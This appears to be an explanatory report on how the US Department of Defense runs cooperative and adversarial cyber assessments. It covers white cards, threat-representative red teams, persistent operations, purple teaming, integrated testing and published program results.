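A card that follows a failed attack needs particular care, because the failure counts in the system's favour and a report that describes only the later events could give the impression that the red team broke in. But a red team has days or weeks and a real attacker may have years, so the failure does not make the rest of the scenario unrealistic. To account for this, OPTEVFOR considers what testers white-carded when it rates the severity of a deficiency, along with the physical access, credentials, knowledge and technical skill an attacker would need.

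Testers can sometimes avoid a card by attacking a copy of the system in a laboratory or on a cyber range. This can show that an attack works and how much damage it does. But OPTEVFOR finds it very difficult to get authentic human responses in a laboratory, and without them it may be unable to judge a system's survivability. Testers could combine the two methods, for example by measuring on a range how long an attack disables a server, then using a card to impose an outage of the same length on a real crew.

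DOT&E required programs to declare such restrictions in the master test plan, explain how they would affect the test's realism and name any substitute. This at least let DOT&E object before the test, when there might still be time to find a safer way to carry out the real attack.

### Relying on expert judgement

Safety or current operations prevent testers from measuring some effects. For example, they won't deliberately crash an aircraft to find out what false navigation data would do. In these cases, DOT&E allowed the test agency to have independent experts rate the mission effect as minor, major or severe. The 2014 memo did not define the three ratings, so experts could rate the same effect differently.

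The effect of stolen information is harder to measure. DOT&E counted a loss of confidentiality as a possible mission effect, but copying a battle plan doesn't slow down the unit that wrote it. The harm comes later, if an enemy uses the plan. Testers can measure how much the red team copied and whether anyone noticed, but they have to use judgement to estimate what the loss would mean in a war.

An expert's rating may combine several judgements. For example, a red team might blank one operator's screen for four minutes. Testers can time the outage, but someone has to estimate whether the operator would miss a target during that time, and someone else may have to estimate whether the miss would matter. A one-word rating such as "major" doesn't show which of these estimates was doubtful. Experts could make their ratings easier to check by writing down each step and rating the effect independently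 before they compare answers.

Independence is also hard to arrange because the people who know a system best often work for its program office or manufacturer. OPTEVFOR works with system experts to relate attacks to their effects on the mission, and program offices pay for the experts' time. The experts' interest in the result is a good reason for the test agency to make the final rating, though the experts may be right and an outsider could easily misjudge an unfamiliar weapon.

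Judgement also affects the results of attacks that do take place. OPTEVFOR's red team does not carry out destructive attacks, and it may try only some of the possible ones. Observers therefore often see milder effects than those in the deficiency sheets, where testers describe what an attacker could achieve. Those descriptions are estimates, but they may be a better guide than the measured effects to what an enemy would do.

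### Fraud and lost money

An attacker who redirects payments in a financial system has no reason to slow it down. The system may process every invoice on time, including the false ones, so a count of completed transactions would not reveal the fraud. The 2014 DOT&E memo therefore required testers to evaluate fraud alongside other mission effects.

DOT&E's *Cyber Economic Vulnerability Assessments* (2015) set out how to do these assessments. The December 2024 manual replaced this memo too, and the interim guidebook has an appendix on the current requirements. Under the 2015 procedure, testers worked with auditing experts to write scenarios that ranged from small frauds to attacks that could cause the government serious economic harm. A scenario could include a diversion to make someone else look guilty, or pressure on the employees who approve payments. The red team had help from one expert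 on the system and another on turning access into money.

About 90 days before the attack, the red team, the defenders and the program office talked through the scenarios in a tabletop exercise. The memo's sample schedule then ran for about six weeks:

| Day | Activity |
|---|---|
| 30 days before | The red team scans the system and looks for a route in |
| 14 days before | It takes up positions on the network |
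| Attack day | It tries to gain unauthorised access |
| 7 days after | It carries out the approved fraud scenarios |
| 14 days after | If necessary, it demonstrates the effects on a separate copy of the system |

If the red team could not break in, it continued as an insider with legitimate access. Like using a white card, this gave up evidence about the break-in so that the rest of the test could go ahead. It is easier to justify than a white card, because an employee who already has an account can commit fraud without breaking in.

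The defenders were supposed to work as normal during the attack. But they had already discussed the scenarios and signed the ground rules, so they knew roughly what to expect. Their detection times would probably have been shorter than in a real fraud. The tabletop exercise made the test safer and helped everyone agree on the scenarios, but it somewhat weakened the evidence about detection.

A separate group of analysts searched real transactions, past and current, for signs of fraud. DOT&E suggested starting with two years of data. The warning signs included duplicate invoices, payments far above a supplier's average, invoices dated before the order, and purchases split to stay below an approval limit. If an official may approve up to $10,000, for example, two $9,000 orders from the same supplier on the same day are worth checking. Fraud experts or people who knew the data well then had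 to examine each exception, because many would have innocent explanations.

Searching the transaction records may reveal that someone has already stolen money, even if the red team's simulated attack fails. The search can't reveal a way to steal money that nobody has used yet, but the red team may find one. In its later planning guide, DOT&E asked for both a cyber team and an accounting firm.

Testers can't easily estimate the loss when the red team has to stop before it moves real money. Suppose the team creates a false supplier on a copy of a payment system and gets three invoices for $40,000 each through the software's checks. The testers can report that the software would have released $120,000. They can't call this the expected loss, because on the real system a clerk might have questioned the second invoice, or a thief might have sent fifty more.

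## What makes a test attack representative of a real threat

The result of an adversarial assessment depends on how closely the red team resembles the system's real attackers. In 2014 DOT&E told testers to treat cyber threats with the same rigour as missiles, artillery and the other threats they had imitated for decades. Engineers can build a practice missile that flies as fast and as low as an enemy's, but hackers are harder to copy because much of their danger comes from skill and patience, and because they hide their best methods.

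A red team is threat-representative if it matches the methods, skill and access that intelligence agencies attribute to likely attackers. How well a test represents a threat also depends on how much time the attackers have and what they want. A spy who hopes to copy files for years will move slowly and avoid breaking anything, while a saboteur may wait for a war and then do as much damage as possible in an hour. A team can match the real threat in some respects but not others. Experts who get only two weeks, for example, have the right skill but too little time. A report that simply calls a test "representative" doesn't show these differences.

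### How intelligence agencies set the threat

DOT&E required each test plan to name the specific threat the red team would portray, and told planners to consider the attacker's intent and possible routes. Planners also had to state whether the intelligence community had validated the threat, meaning that analysts had confirmed that it fairly described real attackers.

The Department of Defense's instruction on cyber red teams, DoDI 8585.01 (DoD, 2024), took effect in January 2024. It directs the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) to profile cyber attackers using all available sources, including intercepted signals. The DIA sends its reports on the attackers' capabilities and methods to DOT&E and the heads of the red teams, among others.

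Test planners then apply this material to a particular system. In its guide to master test plans, DOT&E tells them to cite the DIA's latest general assessment of threats to computer networks and any threat documents the military service has validated for the system. Navy planners also use a validated online lifecycle threat (VOLT) report to find out which attackers are active where the Navy will use or store the system. If the Navy plans to modernise the system in stages, OPTEVFOR wants planners to also consider how crews will use it later.

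Secrecy limits how much intelligence about attackers a test can use. DOT&E wrote in *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, part of its report on fiscal year 2023, that test teams could not fully imitate advanced attackers because the intelligence on them was highly classified. Some of this secrecy is justified, because if a red team used an enemy's secret technique in front of hundreds of people, the enemy might learn that the United States had discovered it. But it also means that units never practise against some of the most dangerous methods the government knows about.

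Intelligence agencies can't describe an attack that nobody has noticed, so a red team that used only known methods would miss new ones, even if it copied the known ones perfectly. This is a good reason to let the team improvise during the test.

### Where the attacker starts

An outsider has no authorised access and has to come in through a connection to another network. An insider is a trusted person with legitimate access, such as an administrator who takes a bribe. OPTEVFOR's "nearsider" is in between, presumably someone like a visiting contractor, who can get close to the equipment but has no account on it.

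A system can do well against one of these attackers and badly against another. A strong firewall may stop an outsider for weeks but do nothing about a technician who plugs an infected laptop into the equipment behind it. A failed attack from outside is therefore poor evidence about insiders. An attack from inside is likewise poor evidence about outsiders, which matters while the Navy's own red team can work only on site.

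An outsider who steals a password can also gain something like an insider's access. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity Operational Test and Evaluation Priorities and Improvements* (2016), a memo to the test agencies, said years of testing had shown that a dedicated attacker can get in with stolen credentials, given enough time. It told the agencies either to get suitable credentials from the system's staff or to extend the schedule so that the red team could steal them.

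Giving the red team a password has the same drawback as a white card, but it lets the team spend its limited time on what a patient attacker would do after getting in. A longer test still provides evidence about whether the team could steal the password, but it costs more and occupies the team for longer.

### Grading the difficulty of an attack

In 2014 DOT&E told testers to give each attack technique one of three grades:

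| Grade | Who could use the technique |
|---|---|
| Low | Someone without formal training or material support, such as a "script kiddie", an amateur who runs other people's tools |
| Medium | Someone with some formal training and material support |
| High | Only someone with state-of-the-art training and ample material support, such as a nation state |

The grades apply to techniques, not to systems. If a red team can damage the same mission with either a high-grade or a low-grade technique, the low-grade attack is usually the more urgent problem, because far more people could carry it out.

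The scale combines training with resources, but an attacker can have one without the other. A rich criminal with no training might buy a tool that took experts a year to write. Grades also go out of date, because a technique that needs a nation state's resources when testers first record it may need almost none once somebody publishes a program that automates it.

DOT&E wanted the adversarial assessment to show how a system's vulnerability varies with the attacker's experience, among other things. Expert red teams are useful for this because they can try both simple and difficult techniques, whereas a novice team can't show what an expert would achieve. But if the experts go straight to their best technique and succeed, testers won't know whether a novice could also have succeeded.

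In its later planning guide, DOT&E wrote that "an advanced cyber threat is appropriate for all systems", and the interim guidebook of February 2025 kept that standard. A program office therefore can't argue that no foreign government would bother with its supply or payroll system. That argument would be weak anyway, since an attacker may break into an unimportant system to reach an important one connected to it. But under this standard every program needs people who can imitate an advanced attacker, and the Pentagon doesn't have enough of them.

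### From quiet attacks to noisy ones

In the 2016 memo, DOT&E also told test teams to develop attack methods ranging from "difficult to detect" to "easy to detect" and to use them in that order during adversarial assessments. It wanted data on how defenders perform against threats of varying sophistication.

Suppose a red team first copies a few files a day through a connection that staff routinely use. When nobody notices, it copies thousands of files at night. When nobody notices that either, it scans every machine on the network, and an alarm goes off within ten minutes. The testers now know roughly how noisy an attacker has to be before the defenders react. If the team had begun with the scan, the defenders would have been on alert for the rest of the test and might have caught the slow copying only because they were looking for it.

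This approach is hard to fit into a short test because quiet attacks take the longest. A team with ten days may have to abandon its quietest method before the method has a fair chance to work. The last result can also be a little misleading, because defenders who react to the scan may already have been suspicious of the copying.

Defenders may also learn to recognise the red team instead of the threat. Antivirus software may detect a well-known testing tool but miss a program that an enemy wrote for a single attack. In fiscal 2023, DOT&E supported work on changing the signatures of red-team tools so that virus scanners would not recognise them. DoD also requires the host of an exercise to destroy its records of the red team's internet addresses and signatures, and to remove any blocks on those addresses. Otherwise defenders could use this information to stop the next test attack, even though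 it would not help them stop a real one.

### Certified red teams

Before a red team may work across the Pentagon's networks, the National Security Agency (NSA) must certify it and US Cyber Command, which runs military cyber operations, must accredit it. Under DoD's 2024 instruction, the NSA evaluates whether the team can imitate attackers and do so with minimal risk to the networks. The NSA has to review its standards at least once a year.

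The instruction gives these teams three jobs. As "testers", they attack systems that the Pentagon is still developing or buying, and may work openly with the owners. As "assessors", they attack live networks, and only a few "trusted agents" know about their activities. The trusted agents sign non-disclosure agreements and need permission to reveal the targets or when an attack will begin. As "aggressors", the teams play the enemy in military exercises and imitate a particular attacker where possible, at a pace that suits the people in training.

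The conditions of a test affect what its results mean. Assessors who keep an attack secret avoid testing defenders who have been briefed on it. An aggressor that slows down so trainees can keep up may teach them more, but it makes their response times look better than they would be in a war.

Certification sets a minimum standard for a team, but it doesn't prove that the team is as good as the best hackers working for a foreign government. The official responsible for each network still has to authorise the team's work there.

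### Time, safety and closed networks

A red team usually has one or two weeks in a test or exercise, according to DOT&E. A foreign intelligence service can spend months on the same network and pause if defenders become suspicious.

The difference in time matters even when the two attackers are equally skilled. Suppose a team has a 5 percent chance of finding a way in during any given week. If that chance stays the same every week, the team has about a 10 percent chance of success over two weeks and about a 74 percent chance over 26 weeks. A real attacker might do better as it learned about the network, or worse once it had tried its best ideas. In either case, a two-week failure would be weak evidence that a six-month attack would fail.

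Some attack methods are too dangerous to use in tests. DOT&E warned in 2016 that careless testing could damage industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery on ships and bases. In fiscal 2023, it reported that there was not enough capacity on the networks that control nuclear weapons to support operations and testing at the same time. It was paying for a detailed virtual copy of some of the older systems, where red teams could work with less risk. It had also developed a way to safely insert the effects of attacks on identification transponders into aircraft flying in exercises.

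In other cases the testers lack the tools. Many aircraft and vehicles pass data between their components over connections that don't use internet protocols, so a red team that knows only ordinary computer networks could miss the easiest route into an aircraft. In 2016 DOT&E described the ability to test attacks on these connections as "rudimentary" and told the test agencies to develop attacks through radio, radar and sonar as well. By fiscal 2023 its exercise program was using attacks delivered by radio.

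Some networks are closed to testers for legal or commercial reasons. The Pentagon has been moving classified data to commercial clouds, and its main cloud contracts and recent legislation both required independent assessments of how well those clouds would survive an attack. DOT&E reported that limited access to the companies' own infrastructure had prevented these assessments. The testers therefore had no evidence about infrastructure that DOT&E considered a prime target, and that foreign attackers would attack without asking the companies' permission.

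DOT&E's 2016 memo addressed these gaps by counting every device left out of a test as a limitation. Planners had to justify each exclusion by citing safety or operational risk and, where necessary, use other objective evidence, such as earlier scans of the device. These rules make the gaps visible, but earlier scans are weaker evidence than a test attack.

### Months instead of weeks

The Pentagon's main remedy for short tests is to let red teams onto networks well before an exercise begins. DOT&E calls this "persistent cyber operations". The teams search quietly for weaknesses, gain more powerful accounts and move from one machine to another. When the exercise starts, they hand their access to the red team playing the enemy.

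The exercise team then begins inside the network, where a patient enemy would probably be at the start of a war. Unlike a white card, this starting position is itself evidence, because a team actually broke in and the defenders had months to notice. DOT&E reported that the extra time also helps teams find subtler and more widespread weaknesses.

One such operation in fiscal 2023 lasted about six months and supported two combined exercises, Pacific Sentry and Turbo Challenge. Three red teams worked in several parts of the world, on the networks of many headquarters and their subordinate units. The military commands set the objectives, and the specific targets came from real intelligence. That year, the program supported seven combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or a field such as transport. DOT&E planned to offer this support to all of them every year.

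The method works best on networks that are already in use. A new weapon may exist only as a few test models, with no permanent network where a team could hide for six months. The team could still spend that time on the networks the weapon will connect to, but it would have only a short time with the weapon itself. Long operations also occupy people whom other programs need.

### Too few red teams

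In its fiscal 2023 report, DOT&E said the Pentagon's red teams were short of staff and resources. Over several years they had lost many of their experienced and master-level members, partly because private companies paid more. DOT&E expected recovery to take many years and far more money. It warned that the shortage would lead to inadequate testing of new systems and eventually to weapons that could not survive an attack.

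DOT&E partly made up for the lost skill by borrowing experts from national laboratories, universities and companies. In fiscal 2023, these experts helped test the F-35 fighter, among other systems. Borrowing gives a team rare skills for a few weeks, but DOT&E reported that demand for these experts was also growing.

The 2024 instruction should at least make the shortage easier to measure. DoD requires organisations with red teams to report each July on their capacity and the requests they could not meet. Those figures could show whether programs are going without tests or settling for weaker teams.

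In *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of its report on fiscal 2025, DOT&E wrote that the department needed more test staff and red teams to meet growing demand for adversarial testing. The office also wanted more expertise in cloud systems, unusual data protocols and radio links, so some of the gaps from 2016 and 2023 were still open. It planned to study what expertise the department lacked after recent cuts to the testing workforce.

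The Army proposed eliminating funding for the Army Acquisition Red Team in its fiscal 2026 budget request, according to *Assessments and Evaluations Cyber Vulnerabilities*, a summary of the budget line by HigherGov, a company that tracks government spending. The team had tested new technology against realistic threats and supported persistent operations at the combatant commands. The request for the whole budget line, which also covers other work, was $6.4 million, down from $10.1 million the year before.

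According to HigherGov, the Army wanted to focus on fixing vulnerabilities found in earlier assessments. This is reasonable if many flaws remain unrepaired, but it would leave fewer people looking for new ones. The budget request doesn't prove that the team closed, since Congress sets the final budget and the Army could have paid for the team from another account.

### Attackers who use AI

In its fiscal 2025 report, published in March 2026, DOT&E wrote that cyber test teams needed additional expertise in attack and defence methods based on AI and machine learning, to help the department defend itself against advanced foreign governments. This wording does not show how much expertise the teams already had. DOT&E did not state in that chapter that red teams were portraying attackers who use AI, and its request for more expertise suggests that they could not yet do this well.

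DOT&E's exercise program had a different focus earlier, in fiscal 2023, when it developed attacks against AI systems. Such attacks test whether an enemy could fool or disable the military's own AI. The program also planned to look for AI tools that would help red teams plan and carry out their work. These tools could make a small team more productive, but they would make it representative of a real threat only if the team used them as an enemy would.

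The 2014 grades depend on how much training a technique requires, so an AI system that guides an untrained person through a difficult attack would turn a medium-grade technique into a low-grade one. An attacker using AI could also work faster or try many routes at the same time, which would leave defenders less time to ask permission before acting. Intelligence agencies normally have to observe an attacker before describing it, so validated threat profiles may lag when attackers' tools change quickly.

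### When a system withstands a weaker team

If a red team is weaker than the real attacker in every respect and still stops the mission, the real attacker could probably do the same. If the weaker team fails, testers have good evidence only that the system can resist attackers of about that strength. They don't know how much stronger an attack it could withstand.

A failed attack should be much more reassuring when the red team is strong than when it is weak. Suppose an advanced attacker could defeat 80 of 100 systems. A weak red team defeats 48 of those 80 and a strong one defeats 72, and neither defeats any of the other 20.

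| | Weak team | Strong team |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that withstand the test | 52 | 28 |
| Of these, systems that an advanced attacker could defeat | 32 | 8 |
| Share of the apparently safe systems that are not safe | 62% | 29% |

Almost twice as many systems look safe when the weak team tests them, and most of those systems are not safe. In practice nobody knows these proportions, which is a reason to record the team's skill, time and restrictions next to the verdict.

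A weak team can also make detection times look shorter, because its attacks may be easier to notice.

Red teams are rarely weaker than real attackers in every respect. A team may have a password from the program office and a map of the network from the cooperative assessment, both of which a real attacker would have to steal. If the team succeeds with that help, the test doesn't show that a real attacker is likely to steal them. A failure despite the help is more reassuring than a failure by a team that started without it, though the team may still have had too little time or skill.

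A favourable verdict from a weak red team can also stand for a long time. OPTEVFOR's main reasons to retest a system don't include major improvement in the red team since the last test, even though the improved team might now defeat the system.

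## The order of the two phases, and what combining them costs

The cooperative assessment comes first partly to give the red team a map of the network. Without one, a team that has two weeks may spend most of that time working out what it is attacking. DOT&E wrote in its 2014 memo that the cooperative phase should describe the state of a system's cybersecurity and, "when necessary", replace the red team's own reconnaissance. It also told the test agencies to share the results so that programs could correct faults.

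The argument for doing the cooperative assessment first is that it helps make up for the red team having less time than a real attacker, points the team to the most serious weaknesses, and lets the program make repairs before the harder adversarial test. Each benefit depends on an assumption that can be wrong.

### The case for searching first

Getting information from the program's engineers is a fair substitute for months of spying if a patient attacker could eventually have learned the same things. Such an attacker could probably get a network diagram, because many people have copies, but would be less likely to learn of a flaw that testers found only because an engineer sat beside them and explained an undocumented command.

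In 2014, DOT&E let the red team use results from the cooperative assessment if the team had too little opportunity for its own reconnaissance, or to make sure the test covered every critical vulnerability. Most tests are short enough to meet the first condition. By 2018, DOT&E had dropped these conditions from its planning guide, which treats reconnaissance for the red team as a normal part of the cooperative assessment.

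The results also help the red team choose what to attack. Suppose a system has 40 possible routes of attack, six of them serious, and the team needs a day to try each one. If it picked routes at random for ten days, it would try one or two serious ones on average, with about a 15 percent chance of trying none. With a list that identified the six serious routes, it could try them all and have four days left to look for new ones. Skilled attackers don't choose at random, so the list would save them less time than this. But certified red teams are scarce, and the 2014 memo required one only for the adversarial phase, so other testers could do the slow searching.

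The saving depends on how well the cooperative testers rank the weaknesses. If they put a serious weakness near the bottom of the list, the red team may never reach it. The team therefore needs some time to explore on its own. For developmental tests, the Department of War requires plans to define how freely testers may move around the system and adapt to what they find.

Early repairs keep the red team from wasting time on known faults. If a default password gives anyone administrator access, the team will probably use it in the first hour, and testers will learn little about how well the rest of the system resists attack.

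If the adversarial phase came first, the program would often have to pay for a second attack. The red team would break in by whatever route it found, the cooperative testers would then find more weaknesses, and the program would repair them. Nobody would know how the repaired system performed in a mission until a red team attacked it again.

If the adversarial assessment came first, the red team would test the system as the program delivered it, against defenders whom nobody had coached. That would be better evidence of how well the program had done its own security work. But DOT&E has to judge whether a unit can carry out its mission with the system, so it needs evidence about the version the unit will receive.

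### Whether the handover is unfair

An advanced attacker has time to gather much of the information that a system's engineers give the red team. A program manager whose system fails may complain that no real attacker would have had that help, but the complaint is weak for such an attacker, and the red team did stop the mission.

The handover may be more unfair to the defenders. An attacker who spends weeks probing a network gives them weeks in which to notice. If they have a 3 percent chance of noticing on any given day, they have about an 84 percent chance of noticing at least once in 60 days. If the handover reduces the probing to two days, that chance falls to about 6 percent, and the test makes them look worse than they are. The size of this effect in practice is hard to estimate, because an attacker could do much of the research on a supplier's network, where the unit's defenders would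 see nothing.

Testers could make the result easier to interpret by recording which information the red team got from the handover and which it found itself, much as they record white cards. The 2014 data list for the adversarial phase had no entry for the source of the team's knowledge.

### Whether early repairs flatter the system

If the program repairs every copy of the system, the better result is accurate, because units will receive a safer system. The result is misleading if the program repairs only the copy under test, or if it blocks the one route testers used without fixing the underlying cause.

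Retesting helps catch bad repairs. For developmental tests, the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Test and Evaluation Guidebook 2.0, Change 1* (2020) tells testers to verify the correction of every deficiency in critical mission components before adversarial testing. The Department of War's 2026 manual also requires testers to check that repairs don't introduce new weaknesses. For example, if a repair closes the port that technicians use for maintenance, the technicians may open a less secure one to keep working.

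A program could also use a planned repair as an excuse to keep a weak component out of a test. In developmental testing, the 2026 manual bars planners from leaving out a component because they know it will fail, and bars testers from changing their plans for that reason.

Even an honest result describes the system soon after a round of repairs, when it is probably at its best.

### How long to wait between the phases

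DOT&E's 2018 guide advises test agencies to hold the cooperative assessment early enough for the program to reduce its vulnerabilities before the adversarial assessment, but late enough for the findings to still be useful in planning the adversarial assessment. The guide doesn't specify a number of weeks, and it recommends this timing only "if possible". In the military exercises of fiscal 2004, the gap between the search for vulnerabilities and the attack was about six months.

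No single interval between the cooperative and adversarial assessments suits every repair. An administrator can change a password in minutes, while engineers might need a year to redesign a data link. The program can't start repairs until it has the findings, so if the interval is twelve weeks and the testers take ten to write their report, only two weeks remain. The planning checklist in the 2014 memo therefore included a question about whether the cyber team would issue a separate report and provide its data before the adversarial assessment.

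A long gap between the phases makes the findings less accurate. If a program releases new software every eight weeks and waits 24 weeks between the phases, three releases go out in that time. Some of the listed weaknesses will be gone, and the red team may waste a little time on each. New weaknesses are a bigger problem because they are not on the list, so the red team may never look for them. A fresh scan just before the attack would find those that a scanner can recognise.

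Findings can also go out of date even if the program changes nothing. The Department of Defense gives the example of a newly discovered flaw in Windows, which should lead any program that uses the affected version to reassess its risks.

Under the 2014 memo, the test agencies were to assess the risk at each delivery of a frequently upgraded system and propose a suitable level of testing. This requires less testing than repeating both phases for every release, but the agencies have to judge which changes are harmless before anyone has tested them.

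### Defenders who have already met the testers

Defenders who took part in the cooperative assessment have had some practice by the time the red team arrives. If the same people will protect the system in service, their improvement belongs in the result. But if they are one crew out of fifty and the others get no such practice, the test measures only how well the best-prepared crew performs.

These defenders may also be unusually alert because they know another test is coming. A longer gap lets this alertness fade, but the findings also get older. Testers could measure the effect of practice by running the attack against two crews, only one of which had taken part in the cooperative phase. That would be expensive, and with only two crews, a difference between them might have other causes.

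### Three weaknesses with different outcomes

Suppose a computer network controls the fuel supply at an airbase and has three weaknesses. Its database uses a default password, its pump controllers execute any command they receive, and its help desk resets passwords by phone without checking who is calling.

The cooperative testers find the default password, and the program changes it. During the adversarial assessment, the red team tries the old password, including on a backup server. If it works there, the repair was incomplete. If it fails everywhere, testers have good evidence that the program fixed the fault, but they will never find out how much harm the fault could have done. This hardly matters at the airbase, but it could matter to the managers of other systems with the same database, who have to decide how urgently to fix theirs.

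The testers also find the problem with the pump controllers, but the program doesn't fix it because replacing them would take two years. The red team uses the flaw to shut off the pumps. If the defenders notice within ten minutes and the ground crew switches to fuel trucks, the base might lose 2 percent of its flights that day. If nobody notices and the trucks are elsewhere, it might lose 60 percent. The cooperative testers would have described the same flaw in both cases, but an official could reasonably accept a two-year wait in the first case and refuse it in the second.

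The Department of Defense's 2020 guidebook tells programs to disclose unrepaired vulnerabilities to the adversarial team in developmental testing, so the team can measure effects like these. Where nobody can repair a weakness, the Department of War wants developmental testers to identify the traces an attack would leave, so defenders can watch for them. At the airbase, an alarm might sound whenever a pump receives a command from an unfamiliar machine.

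The cooperative testers miss the weakness at the help desk because the planners treated the desk as outside the system. The red team phones the desk, pretends to be a fuel officer and gets a new password. The program has to fix the help desk's procedure and find out why the planners left the desk out, because they may have left out other things for the same reason.

A miss like this also helps show how thorough the search was. Suppose the cooperative testers listed 40 weaknesses, and a red team that has not seen the list then finds eight, six of which are on it. The cooperative testers had found three quarters of what the red team found. If their 40 are also three quarters of all the weaknesses, that suggests a total of about 53. The two teams together have found 42, so about 11 remain. The true number is probably higher, because this method assumes that all weaknesses are equally easy to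 find.

The handover makes this estimate impossible because a red team that starts from the list will find the weaknesses on it. The team could keep some of the benefit by searching on its own for the first few days before opening the list, but those days are a large part of a two-week test.

### The same sequence in development

The 2020 edition of the Pentagon's cyber testing guidebook, which was first published in July 2015, divides the work into six phases. In the first two, the program studies its security requirements and maps where an attacker could get in. In the next two, developmental testers carry out "cooperative vulnerability identification" and an adversarial developmental test. In the last two, operational testers carry out the two assessments that DOT&E requires.

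The developmental steps resemble the operational ones, but their main purpose is to improve the system. During cooperative vulnerability identification, engineers keep testing and fixing until they have removed every known exploitable vulnerability or, where that isn't possible, reduced the risk it poses. The adversarial developmental test then measures how the remaining vulnerabilities affect the mission, and may reveal new ones.

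The contractor repeats both steps until it delivers the system, and the government then carries out both itself. A system is therefore supposed to go through three rounds of cooperative and adversarial testing, first by its manufacturer, then by the government's developmental testers and finally by the operational testers. If the operational testers still find many basic flaws, the earlier rounds were probably weak or the program didn't act on their findings.

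The Pentagon later decided to drop this scheme. In a webinar announcement, DAU said new developmental policy would replace the six phases and the names of the two developmental steps with a repeating cycle of planning, preparing, executing, evaluating and reporting. DAU expected the new manual and guidebook in spring 2024, but version 3 of the guidebook came out in June 2025, according to CSIAC, and the manual followed in February 2026.

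In slides presented in June 2023 and published by CSIAC, the two test offices described a similar future for all cyber testing. They wanted to build up data from many events and hold dedicated tests "as needed" to support data collection. Under that approach, a separate adversarial assessment, until now a fixed step for most connected systems, could become a way to fill gaps in the data.

### Purple teaming

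In purple teaming, attackers and defenders share what they see and fix problems as they go. The 2026 manual defines it a little differently, as a test that uses the knowledge and tools of both the cooperative and adversarial test teams. It requires testers to use adversarial tactics collaboratively, to make the most of limited testing time.

The main advantage of combining the phases is speed. Suppose a red team copies files from a server in the morning and nobody notices. At noon the team tells the defenders, who find that the server was not sending its records to the monitoring system, and an administrator corrects the setting. The team repeats the attack in the afternoon, and an alarm goes off within five minutes. With separate phases, the defenders might not learn about the missed attack until they received a report weeks later, and they might never find out whether their correction worked.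 If the system was already in use, the old setting would have left it exposed to real attackers in the meantime.

The afternoon result shows that the alarm works, but not how quickly the defenders would notice an attack without warning. Suppose the red team tries ten techniques, and the defenders detect three at the first attempt and nine after coaching. Nine out of ten fairly describes what the sensors can now do, but three out of ten is a better guide to how the defenders would cope with an unfamiliar attack. Even that figure may be too favourable, because by the tenth technique the defenders know how the red team likes to work.

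Testers can also confuse the defenders if they search openly and attack secretly at the same time. The defenders might spend an hour investigating a harmless scan while the red team steals files, or they might ignore a real attack because they assume it is part of the scan. Either way, the detection time would depend partly on how the testers arranged the event.

The 2026 manual therefore tells planners to "deconflict" cooperative activities from adversarial ones, to limit harm to the test and make the system's defensive capabilities clearer. It does not prescribe a method. Planners could schedule the two activities on different days or run them on separate parts of the network. They could also keep a log identifying every scan and attack, but this would only help analysts afterwards and wouldn't prevent confusion among defenders during the test.

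The table compares what testers can learn from separate phases and from purple teaming.

| Question | Separate phases | Purple teaming |
|---|---|---|
| How soon can the program make a simple repair? | After the cooperative testers share their findings | Often the same day |
| Can the sensors detect a particular attack? | Yes or no, with little time to adjust and repeat | Yes or no, with repeated attempts after each adjustment |
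| How quickly do unaided defenders notice an attack? | The adversarial phase measures this | Testers can measure it only before they coach the defenders |
| Does the mission succeed under attack? | The adversarial phase measures this | Testers can measure it only if they let the mission run without stopping to help |
| Does a major redesign work? | The adversarial phase can test it if the gap is long enough | The event usually ends before engineers can finish it |

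### Integrated testing

Purple teaming brings attackers and defenders together, while integrated testing combines the work of the organisations that run the tests. DOT&E's March 2026 promise to reduce or even eliminate the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing concerns integrated testing, so a program could adopt it and still keep the red team's attack secret from the defenders.

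Sharing events can save a lot of work. If three organisations scan the same system separately, they need three visits, three sets of preparations and three periods when the system is unavailable. A shared event needs one of each and uses the scarce red teams only once. Operational testers also see problems earlier, when repairs are usually cheaper.

The February 2026 manual includes some protection for independence. Developmental and operational testers may share an event and its data, but each organisation has to evaluate the data for itself. In integrated government events, the test teams also have to write separate objectives for each kind of testing, and the appropriate authorities approve them. These rules should stop a program office from presenting its own conclusions as the operational verdict. They give less protection against a poorly designed event, because two independent analyses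 of the same incomplete data will have the same gaps.

An early event may have gaps of this kind because the system isn't finished and its future defenders haven't been trained. The 2026 manual asks for representative operators and defenders only where "applicable or practicable", and allows stand-ins for the defenders. An engineer who helped build the system might recognise a false sensor reading at once, while a new operator might trust it for an hour. DOT&E's rules for operational tests are stricter than the manual's.

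Evidence from several events can also be hard to combine. The manual allows developmental testers to split a test into parts if they collect the data they would need from a single event. Suppose one team measures a 20-minute detection time in a laboratory, another measures a two-hour recovery on a cyber range, and a third finds that a unit can manage for three hours without the system. On these figures, the mission would survive with 40 minutes to spare. But in a real attack, the same two administrators might have to find the intruder, restore the server and answer calls from the unit, so each job would take longer. Testers would see this only in a test where the same people do all three jobs during a mission.

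Combining the phases also leaves less time for repairs between them. If the search and the attack take place in the same week, the program can change passwords and settings, but it can't redesign anything. The red team then attacks a system that still has most of its deeper faults. This produces useful data on the harm those faults can do, but the program will need another attack later to test its redesign.

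These drawbacks matter less early in development, when engineers mainly need to find faults quickly and will change the system many times before anyone uses it. They matter more when an official has to decide whether to field the system, because the official then also needs to know how well the unit can defend itself. A program could use purple teaming throughout development and still end with one attack that the unit faces unaided.

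If a program can run only one combined event, the secret attack should usually come before the open search, because defenders can't forget what they learn during the search. Testers can still coach them after the attack. The red team can use the findings of earlier developmental tests to plan its attack, as long as nobody tells the defenders which weaknesses it plans to exploit.

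## What the two phases found in individual programs

DOT&E's annual reports include a short article on each program it oversees, so outsiders can follow some systems through the cooperative assessment, the repairs and the adversarial assessment. Most of the detailed findings are in classified reports. DOT&E also tends to summarise both phases together, so readers often can't tell in which phase a particular fault was found.

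| System | Cooperative assessment | Adversarial assessment | Public result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHS GENESIS, health records | November 2017 to June 2018 | September 2018 | Not survivable |
| MHS GENESIS, second round | July to August 2019, January 2020 | August to September 2020 | Not survivable |
| DMIX Release 5, medical data exchange | May 2017 | August to September 2017 | Not survivable |
| JOMIS, field medicine | April 2025 | June 2025 | Left to a later report |
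| ALIS 2.0.2.4, F-35 logistics | 2017 | 2017, incomplete | More testing needed |
| IPPS-A Release 2, Army personnel | August 2018 | Early 2019 | Survivable against a limited outsider |
| IPPS-A Release 3 | Summer 2022 | May 2023 | Known cyber faults fixed by 2025 |
| CPCE Increment 2, command posts | February 2024 | March 2024 | Survivable with trained defenders |
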